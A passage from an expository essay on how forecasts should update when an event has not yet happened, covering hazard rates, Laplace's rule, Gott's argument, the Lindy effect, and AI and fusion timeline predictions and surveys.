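| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer is evidence that the letter is not in the desk, but it also raises the chance that the letter is in the next drawer, because fewer places remain. In the same way, a deadline forecast can fall while the hazard rate rises. Falk and colleagues tell of a geneticist whose dean had said he might phone between 10 and 11 one morning. When the phone had not rung by 10:30, the geneticist correctly thought the call less likely to come at all, but he was also right to be more nervous about putting the next bottle of flies to sleep, because a call would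 interrupt the work.

### Why people get it wrong

Falk and colleagues tested 61 psychology undergraduates and high-school students in Massachusetts on the desk problem and an equivalent one about a late-night bus that may have stopped running. Each person answered one question about the long-run chance and one about the chance for the next step. Thirty-five people judged that the long-run chance falls and 27 judged that the chance for the next step rises, but only 12 judged both. Nobody who had to give numbers got all three right for either question.

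About two thirds of the answers kept one of the starting numbers fixed. Some people kept the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted, which gave 70% for the desk after one empty drawer, 40% after four and 10% after seven. These estimates fall too fast, because each remaining drawer should become more likely as the others turn out to be empty.

Falk and colleagues think many participants treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, instead of a description of what they knew. A statistics course may have made this worse. The participants had all learned that past coin tosses don't affect later ones, and some seemed to apply that lesson to the drawers. One compared the search to a lottery, in which past losses don't matter.

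Participants did better when the story was changed so that the desk has ten drawers, the letter is certainly in one of them, and two are locked. A third of 54 new participants solved this version. In a larger test with 109 students in Jerusalem, 44% gave the right chances for the unlocked drawers as a whole and 67% for the next drawer. But none of these 163 people could then solve the bus problem, probably because it has no obvious equivalent of a locked drawer. To supply one, you would have to imagine a bus that is certain to come by 12:20 and passengers who give up at midnight.

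Forecasters can use the same device by always including a "later or never" row in their table of periods. In the running example, that row starts at 35%. When a year passes without the event, the row's share grows, as the locked drawers' share does.

The chance for the next step doesn't always rise, though. Falk and colleagues also consider a distracted professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. After seven failed attempts, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 61%, and the chance that her next attempt finds it has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. Her failures don't eliminate any drawers from her search, so they only provide evidence that the letter isn't in the desk. A year without the event is similar if it doesn't bring the event any closer.

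### Learning an unknown rate

Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, but the forecaster doesn't know what it is. A convenient way to describe this uncertainty is a gamma distribution, the family that Grace and colleagues fitted to survey answers. They used it for the event time, whereas here it describes the rate:

$$f(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda}.$$

The average rate is $a/b$, with $b$ in years. The forecaster behaves roughly like someone who has already seen $a$ events in $b$ years, and is more confident about the rate when both numbers are larger.

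If the rate is $\lambda$, the chance of $t$ years without the event is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the original distribution by this chance, which gives

$$f(\lambda \mid T > t) \propto \lambda^{a-1} e^{-(b+t)\lambda}.$$

The quiet years are simply added to $b$. The *predictive hazard*, which averages over the rates that are still plausible, is therefore

$$h(t) = \frac{a}{b+t}.$$

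To find the median further wait $m$, use the survival probability $S(t) = \left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^a$ and look for the point at which it has halved:

$$\left(\frac{b+t}{b+t+m}\right)^a = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad m = \left(2^{1/a} - 1\right)(b+t).$$

This grows in proportion to $b+t$, so the longer you have waited, the longer you should expect to go on waiting. The table compares forecasters who all start with an average rate of 5% a year.

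| Belief about the rate | Predictive hazard after 20 quiet years | Median further wait at the start | Median further wait after 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unsure ($a=1$, $b=20$) | 2.5% | 20 years | 40 years |
| Less unsure ($a=2$, $b=40$) | 3.3% | 17 years | 25 years |
| Fairly sure ($a=10$, $b=200$) | 4.5% | 14 years | 16 years |
| Certain | 5% | 14 years | 14 years |

For any distribution over a constant rate, while the event has not occurred, the predictive hazard falls at a speed equal to the variance of the forecaster's current belief about the rate. If the forecaster is certain of the rate, that variance is zero and they learn nothing about the rate from waiting.

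As with the problem of unknown difficulty described earlier, the predictive hazard falls although the true hazard stays constant. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the predictive hazard eventually falls even if the true hazard grows as a power of time, when the forecaster is unsure of its scale. This requires that the forecaster consider scales arbitrarily close to zero possible. If the forecaster is certain that a constant hazard is at least 1% a year, for example, the predictive hazard can never fall below 1%.

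### The Lindy effect

With $a = 1$ and a small $b$, the median further wait is about as long as the wait so far. This is one version of the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things with long pasts to have long futures. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. When an event hasn't happened yet, its absence is what has lasted.

Writers disagree on the exact definition. Some mean only that the expected remaining life grows with age, which requires a falling predictive hazard. Others mean that the remaining life equals the age. Ord notes that if the median remaining life equals the age at every age, the probability of surviving past $t$ must fall in proportion to $1/t$. If the mean remaining life does, that probability must fall in proportion to $1/t^2$, so the median and the mean can't both equal the age at every age.

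Many things don't follow the Lindy effect, which is the main objection to using it as a general rule. Human mortality rises roughly exponentially with age in later life, so an 80-year-old can expect fewer further years than a 40-year-old. Ord shows that when a hazard rate grows exponentially, uncertainty about its scale is no longer enough to produce the effect. This matters for an invention that attracts exponentially growing research effort. If its hazard rate grows by 10% a year from an unknown starting level, and low levels are as plausible as high ones, the predictive hazard eventually settles near 10% a year. From then on, the median further wait is about seven years, however long people have already waited.

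### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession, used earlier to forecast whether Juan Guaidó would be arrested, is also a way to learn an unknown rate. It assumes that the event has the same chance in every trial and that, before any trials, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ trials without the event, the chance that it happens in the next trial is $1/(n+2)$.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. After 5,000 years of daily sunrises, the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) lists the logician John Venn and the economist John Maynard Keynes among those who ridiculed the rule. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to the assumption that every frequency was equally plausible at the start, because even in Laplace's time "the sun always rises" deserved more weight than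 "the sun rises on 63% of days".

Another problem with the rule is that its forecast depends on what counts as a trial, which is sometimes arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade. The other treats each year as a trial and gives 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and the second gave it 9%.

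Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to divide time into ever shorter trials. After $T$ years without the event, the chance of $t$ more years without it becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + t/T},$$

which is 50% for the second decade. This is the gamma formula with $a = 1$ and with $T$ in place of $b+t$. The answer no longer depends on the length of a trial, but it still contains one imaginary event, which makes very low rates implausible. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period is short. One year after work starts on a fusion reactor, for example, it would give a 50% chance of success in the second year.

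### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He assumed that his visit came at a random point in the Wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that it came in the middle half. If so, the Wall would last for another one third to three times its present age, or about 2.7 to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later. In general, the argument gives a chance of $1/(1+Y)$ that something will last at least another $Y$ times its present age.

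The main objection to Gott's claim comes from *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008). The claim is correct if you know only that something is in progress, because half of all such things are in the first half of their lives. But once you know its age, you have to compare it with other things of that age, and the forecast depends on how long they usually last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its 1999 age. Gott's formula gives that a 50% chance, but Gott declined, although Caves offered him two-to-one odds. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

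Gott's own tests look much more successful. He made predictions for the 44 plays running in New York on the day his paper appeared, and by 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. But Ord shows why such tests can succeed even when individual forecasts are bad. Suppose everyone estimated, every year of their lives, that they would live as long again as they already had. Half of these estimates would be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of mortality, even though children would be far too pessimistic and old people far too optimistic.

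Gott's formula holds for a known age if the forecaster's prior probability for a total duration $T$ is proportional to $1/T^2$. Gott's Bayesian version starts from $1/T$ and multiplies by another $1/T$, because something that lasts longer is less likely to be at any particular age when you find it. Caves replies that something that lasts longer is also more likely to be in progress when you look, which cancels the second factor, so the formula needs a prior proportional to $1/T^2$ from the start. Because that prior favours no particular timescale, Caves accepts the formula only for things with no identifiable timescale, which excludes dogs and most human institutions.

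### The response to waiting is already in the curve

Caves's objection applies to any forecast. Someone who has a probability for every possible event time has already decided what to believe if the event hasn't happened by a given date. If the forecaster learns nothing except that it hasn't, the only correct update is to strike out the dates that have passed and scale up the rest, as the running example did for year 4. Year 14 works the same way:

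| Deadline | Forecast at the start | Calculation | Forecast after one quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 35% | (35 − 10)/90 | 27.8% |
| Year 14 | 65% | (65 − 10)/90 | 61.1% |

This accounts for both the lost time and what the forecaster has learned. Imagine 100 equally likely futures for a research problem. In 50 of them the problem is easy and has a 60% chance of being solved in any decade. In the other 50 it is hard and has a 10% chance.

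| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in the first decade | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Solved in the second decade | 12 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Still unsolved | 8 | 40.5 | 48.5 |

The forecast for 20 years is 51.5%. If the first decade passes without a solution, 65 futures remain, and 16.5 of them have a solution in the second decade, so the forecast becomes 25.4%. The last column gives this answer without separating easy futures from hard ones. Separating them shows the effect of learning. If the forecaster learned nothing from the first decade, the forecast for the remaining decade would be 35%. But only 20 of the 65 remaining futures are easy, so the chance that the problem is easy has dropped from 50% to 31%, which lowers the forecast to 25.4%.

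A forecaster who updates the curve this way and then lowers the forecast again because "it's obviously harder than we thought" has counted the quiet decade twice. A second reduction makes sense only if there is other news or the original curve was wrong.

Two forecasters can have the same curve for different reasons. One thinks the problem may be hard. The other is certain that the chance will drop from 35% in the first decade to 25.4% in the second, perhaps because funding will run out. They should update in the same way as long as the event doesn't occur and no other evidence arrives. But news that the funding will continue should matter a lot to the second forecaster and much less to the first.

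Comparing windows of equal length shows how much a quiet period changes the outlook. If the hazard rate is constant within each period of the running example, the event originally has a 27.6% chance of happening in the first three years. After one quiet year, its chance of happening in the next three is 27.8%, so the quiet year has changed almost nothing except the time left. After four quiet years, however, the chance for the next four is 22%, compared with 35% for the first four.

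### When a quiet period says little

A quiet period is strong evidence only if someone had good reason to expect the event during it. To compare two theories, multiply their odds by the ratio of the survival probabilities they imply:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{S_A(t)}{S_B(t)}.$$

For the research problem, a decade without a solution has a 40% chance if the problem is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard, so even odds that it is easy become 4 to 9. If the easy version had only a 2% chance of being solved in the first decade, and the hard version had none, the odds would barely move. Similarly, a forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance within five years and 50% within twenty should still give it a 49.5% chance by the original deadline if it hasn't happened after five years, so its absence until then is no reason to fault the forecast.

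Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar calculation for AI in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), counting 56 years from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field. If AI had had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance of waiting that long would have been only 0.3%. But the wait does little to distinguish an expected time of 200 years from one of two million, because the chance of waiting that long is 76% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

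Visible progress can matter much more than the fact that an event hasn't happened yet. Someone forecasting when a house will be finished learns more from whether it has a roof than from its being unfinished after three months. In the earlier example of an event that needs three steps, seeing two of them happen raised the forecast even though six months had passed without the event.

Caves gives an example from baseball. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series for 99 years, so Gott's formula gave them a 50% chance of going at least another 99 years without a title. But players, managers and owners change much faster than that, and the Cubs had the best record in North American baseball at the time. They won the World Series in 2016.

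### Semi-informative priors for AI

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed attempt to calculate what non-occurrence implies about AI. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had not been built. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

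Laplace's rule, with one trial a year and 64 failures by the end of 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project deserves such odds. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, $1/N$, chosen by looking at comparable projects. After $n$ failures, the chance in the next trial is

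$$\frac{1}{N + n/v},$$

where $v$ controls how quickly the forecaster learns. This is the gamma formula again, with $a = v$ and $b = vN$. The results below use $v = 1$, which Davidson prefers.

| Chance in the first year | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

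Davidson's central choice for the chance of AGI being built in the first year of research is 1/300, based partly on how long other research fields took to reach their main goals. From that start, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance by less than a fifth. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. A forecaster who gave AGI by 2036 much less than a 5% chance must have believed from the beginning that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

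Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, also raises the 8.9% in the table to 12%, because it removes most of the failures. Counting trials by research effort instead of years raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting them by computing power raises it to 15%. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so many trials fall before 2036. After combining these versions and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson settled on 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

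Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model with diagrams and sets out its assumptions, including that AGI development is a series of separate trials. One reader of the post called the framework useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that its chance of success would reveal nothing about later ones. Davidson had already addressed part of this objection in his report. He uses the trials to build a distribution over the total effort required, and a first-year chance of 1/300 can be judged by what it implies, such as a 25% chance of success within a century.

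Davidson also tried models in which several steps must be completed in order. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises and later falls, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. The models agree because neither includes information about how many steps remain. Adding information about the state of the research would end that agreement. This result therefore answers the objection about trials, but the framework is still not a good substitute for examining the research itself.

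A reply to Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, argues that the estimates are too late. Many more people ask when AI will arrive near the end of the wait than at the beginning, so a random person who asks is probably close to the end. If the number of people asking grows exponentially, the typical one lives one doubling before AGI. This is Gott's argument with people in place of years. It has the same weakness, because a forecaster who knows how long the field has existed and how many people work in it can no longer reason as a random person from its whole history.

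The framework's largest omission is visible progress, which Davidson left out deliberately and describes as the most important evidence for some people. With the central first-year chance of 1/300, five more years without AGI would lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/369, and the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. In 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI, under a somewhat different definition, an 80% chance before 2100, four times Davidson's central estimate. Years without AGI can only lower the framework's forecast, so the higher estimate must come from other evidence, such as what AI systems had visibly learned to do, or from different starting assumptions.

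## Whether an event can stay the same number of years away

A year in which the event doesn't happen also changes the answer to a question about its date. If the hazard rate has the right shape, the laws of probability allow a forecaster to say that an event is 20 years away and still say 20 ten years later, even though the forecaster may seem to have learned nothing.

### How the median date moves

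The accumulated hazard between today, $t$, and the median arrival date, $m$, is always the natural logarithm of 2, because that is the amount that halves the survival probability:

$$\int_t^m h(u)\,du = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

When a short quiet period passes, its hazard drops out at the near end of this interval. To keep the total at 0.69, the median date has to move later until it has taken in the same amount at the far end. Each quiet year removes $h(t)$, and each year added at the far end supplies $h(m)$, so the median date moves at the rate

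$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{h(t)}{h(m)}.$$

The number of years away, $m - t$, therefore changes at the rate $h(t)/h(m) - 1$. *Characterization of Bathtub Distributions via Percentile Residual Life Functions* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Romo, 2010) gives this formula for any percentile and credits it to a 1993 paper by Launer.

In the running example, the hazard is 0.105 in the first year and 0.062 a year around the median. The ratio is 1.7, so one quiet year moves the median date 1.7 years later, from year 8.2 to year 9.9. The event was 8.2 years away and is now 8.9 years away. After 3.3 quiet years, the median reaches year 14 and is 10.7 years away. From then on, the median depends on what the forecaster believes about the years after 14, which the three original numbers don't cover.

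If the hazard rate is constant, the ratio is one and the event stays the same number of years away. If the rate is rising, the ratio is below one and the event gets closer, though by less than a year per year. If the rate is falling, the ratio is above one and the event gets further away. The table shows three forecasters who all start with a median of 20 years. The last one is the "very unsure" forecaster from the previous section.

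| Hazard rate | Years away after 20 quiet years | Years away after 60 quiet years | Chance of 60 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to time | 8 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Constant at 3.5% a year | 20 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Falls, because the rate is unknown | 40 | 80 | 25% |

In the expert panel's forecast for AGI, the rate rises from about 1.7% a year now to 2.7% around the median of 2057. The current rate is 0.63 times the rate at the median, so a year without AGI or other news should move the median about seven and a half months later.

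The formula compares today's hazard rate with the hazard rate at the median date, so the remaining wait can start to shrink while the hazard rate is still falling. Engineers see this in products with a "bathtub" hazard rate, which is high at first because of manufacturing defects, then low, then high again as parts wear out. Launer proved that the remaining life of such a product peaks before its hazard rate reaches its lowest point.

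The ratio is never negative, so waiting alone can't move a median date earlier. It is zero only if the event has no chance of happening now. If a forecaster's median is 2045 in 2025 and still 2045 in 2035, and the event hasn't happened, the forecaster must either have given it no chance of happening in those ten years or have since seen evidence that it will come sooner than they thought.

### The price of saying "20 years" for sixty years

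"Always 20 years away" can therefore be a coherent forecast, but the longer the event takes, the less likely that wait was under the forecaster's model. With a constant hazard rate and a 20-year median, each 20-year period has a one in two chance of passing without the event, so 60 years have a one in eight chance.

Suppose a forecaster has said "20 years" every January for sixty years, meaning an even chance that the event happens within that time, and it still hasn't happened. If the forecasts were right, the chance of waiting this long was one in eight, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. About forty of the median dates have passed without the event, but the forecasts overlap so much that together these misses are only as surprising as three coin tosses that all come up tails. The chance depends heavily on the number of years. It would have been one in four for someone who said "30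 years" throughout, and one in 4,096 for someone who said "5 years".

Whether one in eight should count against the model depends on the alternatives. Under a rival model with a constant rate and a median of 100 years, the chance of sixty quiet years is 66%, so the wait multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by about five. Under a rival whose hazard rises in proportion to time, as in the table, the chance was only 0.2%, so the wait favours the original model over that rival.

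A forecaster who gives some probability to slower models can't keep saying that the event is the same number of years away. For example, a forecaster might start out 80% sure of a constant rate with a 20-year median and give the other 20% to a slower model with a 100-year median. The overall median is then 25 years. If sixty years pass without the event, the slower model becomes the more likely one, at 57%, and the median is 46 years away. Giving the same answer throughout requires complete certainty about the rate, which is hard to justify for an invention that nobody has made before.

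Doubt about whether the event will ever happen has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance and otherwise expects a constant rate, with an overall median of 20 years. After 20 years without the event, the median is 24 years away, and after 40 it is 37 years away. After about 54 years, "never" becomes more likely than not, so the forecast no longer has a median date.

A median that stays the same number of years away doesn't prove that the hazard rate is constant, either. The rate could alternate between 5% a year for one decade and 1.93% a year for the next. The rates over any 20 consecutive years would still add up to 0.69, so the median would always be 20 years away, but the chance of the event in the coming decade would vary between 18% and 39%. Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Shaked (2010), in *The Decreasing Percentile Residual Life Aging Notion*, construct another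 pair of different curves that have the same remaining wait to one percentile at every age. Testing whether a forecaster believes in a constant rate therefore requires asking about other percentiles too. If every percentile stays the same distance away, the rate must be constant.

### The record of AI predictions

Critics of AI forecasting often say that human-level AI has been about 20 years away since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this with a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 were predictions of when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single date, taking the midpoint if the prediction was a range.

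Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away. A set of 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but far enough away that the predictor's career will end before anyone can prove them wrong.

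The paper also drew a more damaging conclusion, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. This turned out to be a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *rested on* expert authority. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had made more than one prediction and so appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by profession:

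| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but described the data as "incredibly sparse". The preference clearly varies between groups. It is strongest among people who had chosen to work on general AI, and they probably chose that work partly because they thought it could succeed soon.

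AI could seem to stay the same number of years away without anyone changing a forecast, because of who publishes predictions. People who expect AI in a hundred years have less reason to publish a date, so each decade's published predictions come mostly from people who think it is close. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. If someone else had written the same in 2005, the two predictions together would make AI look permanently 20 years away, even if neither person ever changed their date.

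The formula for the median applies to one person's successive forecasts. The laws of probability don't connect what Simon believed in 1965 with what a stranger believed forty years later, so the cluster can't show that anyone was incoherent. It is some evidence of inaccuracy, because people kept expecting AI too early. But the failures are not independent, since all the predictions concern the same event and a single delay makes them all wrong. Some failures are also worse than others, because a median date has an even chance of passing without the event, whereas Simon predicted it with near certainty.

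### Just in time for the predictor

A rival theory is that people predict the technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the year each predictor would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, the years matched for each of them.

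Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. The writer Kevin Kelly named the idea after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, states as a law that most of the favourable predictions about future technology are for dates within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly gathered predictions of the "singularity", the point at which superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable. Half of them were for dates within the predictor's lifetime, on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100.

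The two theories are often mentioned together, but they conflict on how one person's forecasts change with age. If people always say "20 years", the predicted date moves one year later every year. If they always predict the event for the end of their lives, the date stays roughly fixed and the number of years shrinks. Someone who expects to die at 80 would say "30 years" at 50 and "10 years" at 70.

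Neither test of the theory found that people tend to predict human-level AI near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates came within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses a version of the same database to compare predictors' ages with how many years away they said human-level AI was. If people aimed for the end of their lives, older people would give much shorter times, but the correlation was only −0.017.

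These results count against predictions clustering around the predictor's time of death. They don't refute Kelly's weaker wording, because almost any middle-aged person who says "20 years" is naming a date within their own lifetime. AI Impacts suggests that the theory may hold for mind uploading, which could save the predictor's life directly, even if it fails for human-level AI.

### Surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2022

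Surveys avoid some of the selection bias in published predictions because they include researchers who would not have announced a date themselves. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060, so the milestone had gone from about 45 years away to about 38.

Waiting alone can't explain even this small change, since it never moves a median earlier. With a constant hazard rate, six quiet years would have moved the date to 2067. Either good news about AI made up the difference, or the 2022 respondents, who were a different sample, had different views from the start. (The much larger shift in 2023 belongs with the question of genuine changes of mind.)

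Another reason not to treat a survey's average curve as one person's forecast is that the two can change differently as time passes. Suppose half of a group is certain of a constant rate with a median of 5 years, and the other half is certain of a constant rate with a median of 100 years. Their average curve reaches 50% after 16 years. If ten years pass without the event, everyone gives the same answers as before, and the group's median is still 16 years away. But a single forecaster who started with that average curve would now think the slow rate much more likely, and would put the median 66 years away. A group can therefore keep an event at a constant distance because its members don't learn from one another.

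It is better to ask the same people twice, as the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* did with 49 researchers from the 2016 round. Over the 3.35 years between surveys, their combined median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, so it went from about 46 years away to about 56.

For waiting alone to have caused this, the hazard rate between the two surveys would have to be 4.2 times the average rate between 2062 and 2076. If the rate fell by a constant percentage each year, it would start at about 2.7% a year in 2016 and drop to about 0.6% by 2070. The researchers would have had to give an 8% chance that machines would outperform people at every task before the end of 2019, and to expect the yearly chance to keep falling over the following decades.

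Hardly anyone holds that view of AI research. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies a rate of 1.5% a year until 2029 and 1.9% afterwards. The survey's respondents were not the same people as the 49 researchers, but if the 49 had roughly that curve, waiting would have moved their median by about three years, not 14.

The rest was a change of mind or chance. With only 49 people, the overall change was not statistically significant. In the fixed-years framing, the p-value was 0.03, meaning that a difference at least as large would come up about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. In the fixed-probabilities framing, it was 0.86. Only the fixed-years framing gives evidence of a real shift, and a single result of 0.03 among several tests is not strong evidence.

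Respondents could also easily keep an event at the same distance by accident, because both surveys asked about years "from now". A researcher who remembered the 2016 answers and repeated them in 2019 would have moved every date more than three years later without intending to. Asking about calendar years would avoid this, but repeating an old answer would then leave the date fixed, which is also wrong unless the event had no chance of happening in between.

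The 2019 survey also included researchers who had not taken part before. Their median was 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample when analysed in the same way. If the two medians were comparable, a shift of two years over the 3.35 years between surveys would imply a hazard ratio of about 0.6, which a moderately rising rate would produce. But the new respondents were asked about an easier milestone, more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task, which by itself should have made their date earlier.

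### Nuclear fusion

People have made the same joke about fusion power for longer, and the data on it are better. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected remarks from 45 publications between 1985 and 2022 and fitted a curve to the number of years stated in each. The table shows their figures for the first fusion power on the grid, counting back from 2022. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

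| Year | Years away | Implied date | Movement of the date per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | – |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 years |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 years |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 years |

Fusion was therefore "always 30 years away" only from about 2002 to 2012. The predicted wait grew in the decade before that and shrank by ten years in the decade after.

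A hazard ratio of 1.9 would explain the movement in the 1990s only if researchers had thought a fusion plant might start supplying power at almost any moment. A plant takes many years to design and build, so its near-term hazard rate is practically zero, and so is the ratio. The expected date should then stay fixed while time passes without news, as it did after 2012. The slippage before then must have come from bad news, earlier overconfidence or a change in who was making the predictions.

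The physicist Peter Turchi recalls an even less favourable pattern in *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022). The reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away at 20, and 30 years away at 30. The predicted date therefore moved two years later every year. Such forecasts are coherent for someone who knows only how long the research has lasted and applies the Lindy effect. On that view, the chance of going from year 10 to year 60 without a reactor is one in six. But the people who briefed Turchi had designs, budgets and experimental results, so they should not have been forecasting from the age of their programme alone.

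The fusion figures are rough. Many of the 45 remarks are guesses, and some only repeat the joke, including one from 2003 that fusion had been 50 years away since the writer was a boy. Takeda and colleagues included these, reasoning that anyone who repeats the joke probably shares the sentiment. A straight line fitted to the data shows no statistically significant trend, and the rise and fall in the table appear only when a curve is fitted instead. As with the AI predictions, the remarks come from different people in different decades, so they show how published opinion in the field changed but not whether any one physicist's forecasts were coherent.

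## Separating elapsed time from changes of mind in AI timelines

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028. By January 2026, it was the end of 2030. Part of that shift comes from nine months passing without AGI, and only the rest is a change of mind. Separating the two requires the forecaster's earlier cumulative probability curve.

### The procedure

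Suppose a forecaster publishes a new forecast at date $t$, and the event has not happened by then. Updating the old curve for that fact alone, as before, gives the *carried-forward forecast*. The difference between the new forecast and the carried-forward one is the *genuine revision*:

$$\text{genuine revision} = F_{\text{new}}(D) - \frac{F_{\text{old}}(D) - F_{\text{old}}(t)}{1 - F_{\text{old}}(t)}.$$

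Suppose a year passes without the event, and the forecaster in the running example then gives it a 30% chance of happening by year 4 and a 70% chance by year 14.

| Deadline | Old forecast | Carried forward | New forecast | Time decay | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 35% | 27.8% | 30% | −7.2 points | +2.2 points |
| Year 14 | 65% | 61.1% | 70% | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

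The forecaster now gives the event a higher probability by each deadline than the old curve implies. Someone who compared only the published numbers would mistakenly conclude that the forecaster had become more doubtful about year 4.

For a date question, the carried-forward median is the date at which the old curve reaches the midpoint between its value at $t$ and 100%. In the example, that midpoint is 55%, which the old curve reaches in year 9.9. If the forecaster now gives a median of year 9, the published median has moved later, from 8.2 to 9, but the genuine revision is about a year earlier, from 9.9 to 9.

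### When only a median is available

A median alone doesn't show how much probability the forecaster gave to the period that has passed, so it gives only a range for the carried-forward date. If the hazard rate never falls, the median moves later by at most the time that has passed.

A falling hazard rate can move the median further, with no general upper limit. The Weibull curves used earlier show how quickly this grows. If the old median was $m$ years away and $s$ years have passed, the carried-forward median is

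$$\left(m^k + s^k\right)^{1/k}$$

years from the date of the old forecast. For a median 20 years away and one quiet year, this is 20.02 years if the hazard rises in proportion to time ($k=2$), 21 if it is constant and almost 30 if $k$ is one half. The last curve gives the event a 14% chance of happening in the first year, so you can often rule it out by asking whether the forecaster could have believed that.

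### The 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers

The surveys by Grace and colleagues provide two points on the old curve for high-level machine intelligence, the dates by which it has a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving. The first survey ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and the second from 5 to 24 October 2023, about 15 months later.

The hazard rates calculated earlier from the 2022 forecast imply about a 2% chance that the milestone would arrive between the surveys. If the later rate, 1.9% a year, continues past 2060, elapsed time alone changes the results as follows.

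| | 2022 forecast | Carried forward | 2023 forecast | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2029 | 2030 | 2027 | 3 years earlier |
| 50% date | 2060 | 2061 | 2047 | 14 years earlier |
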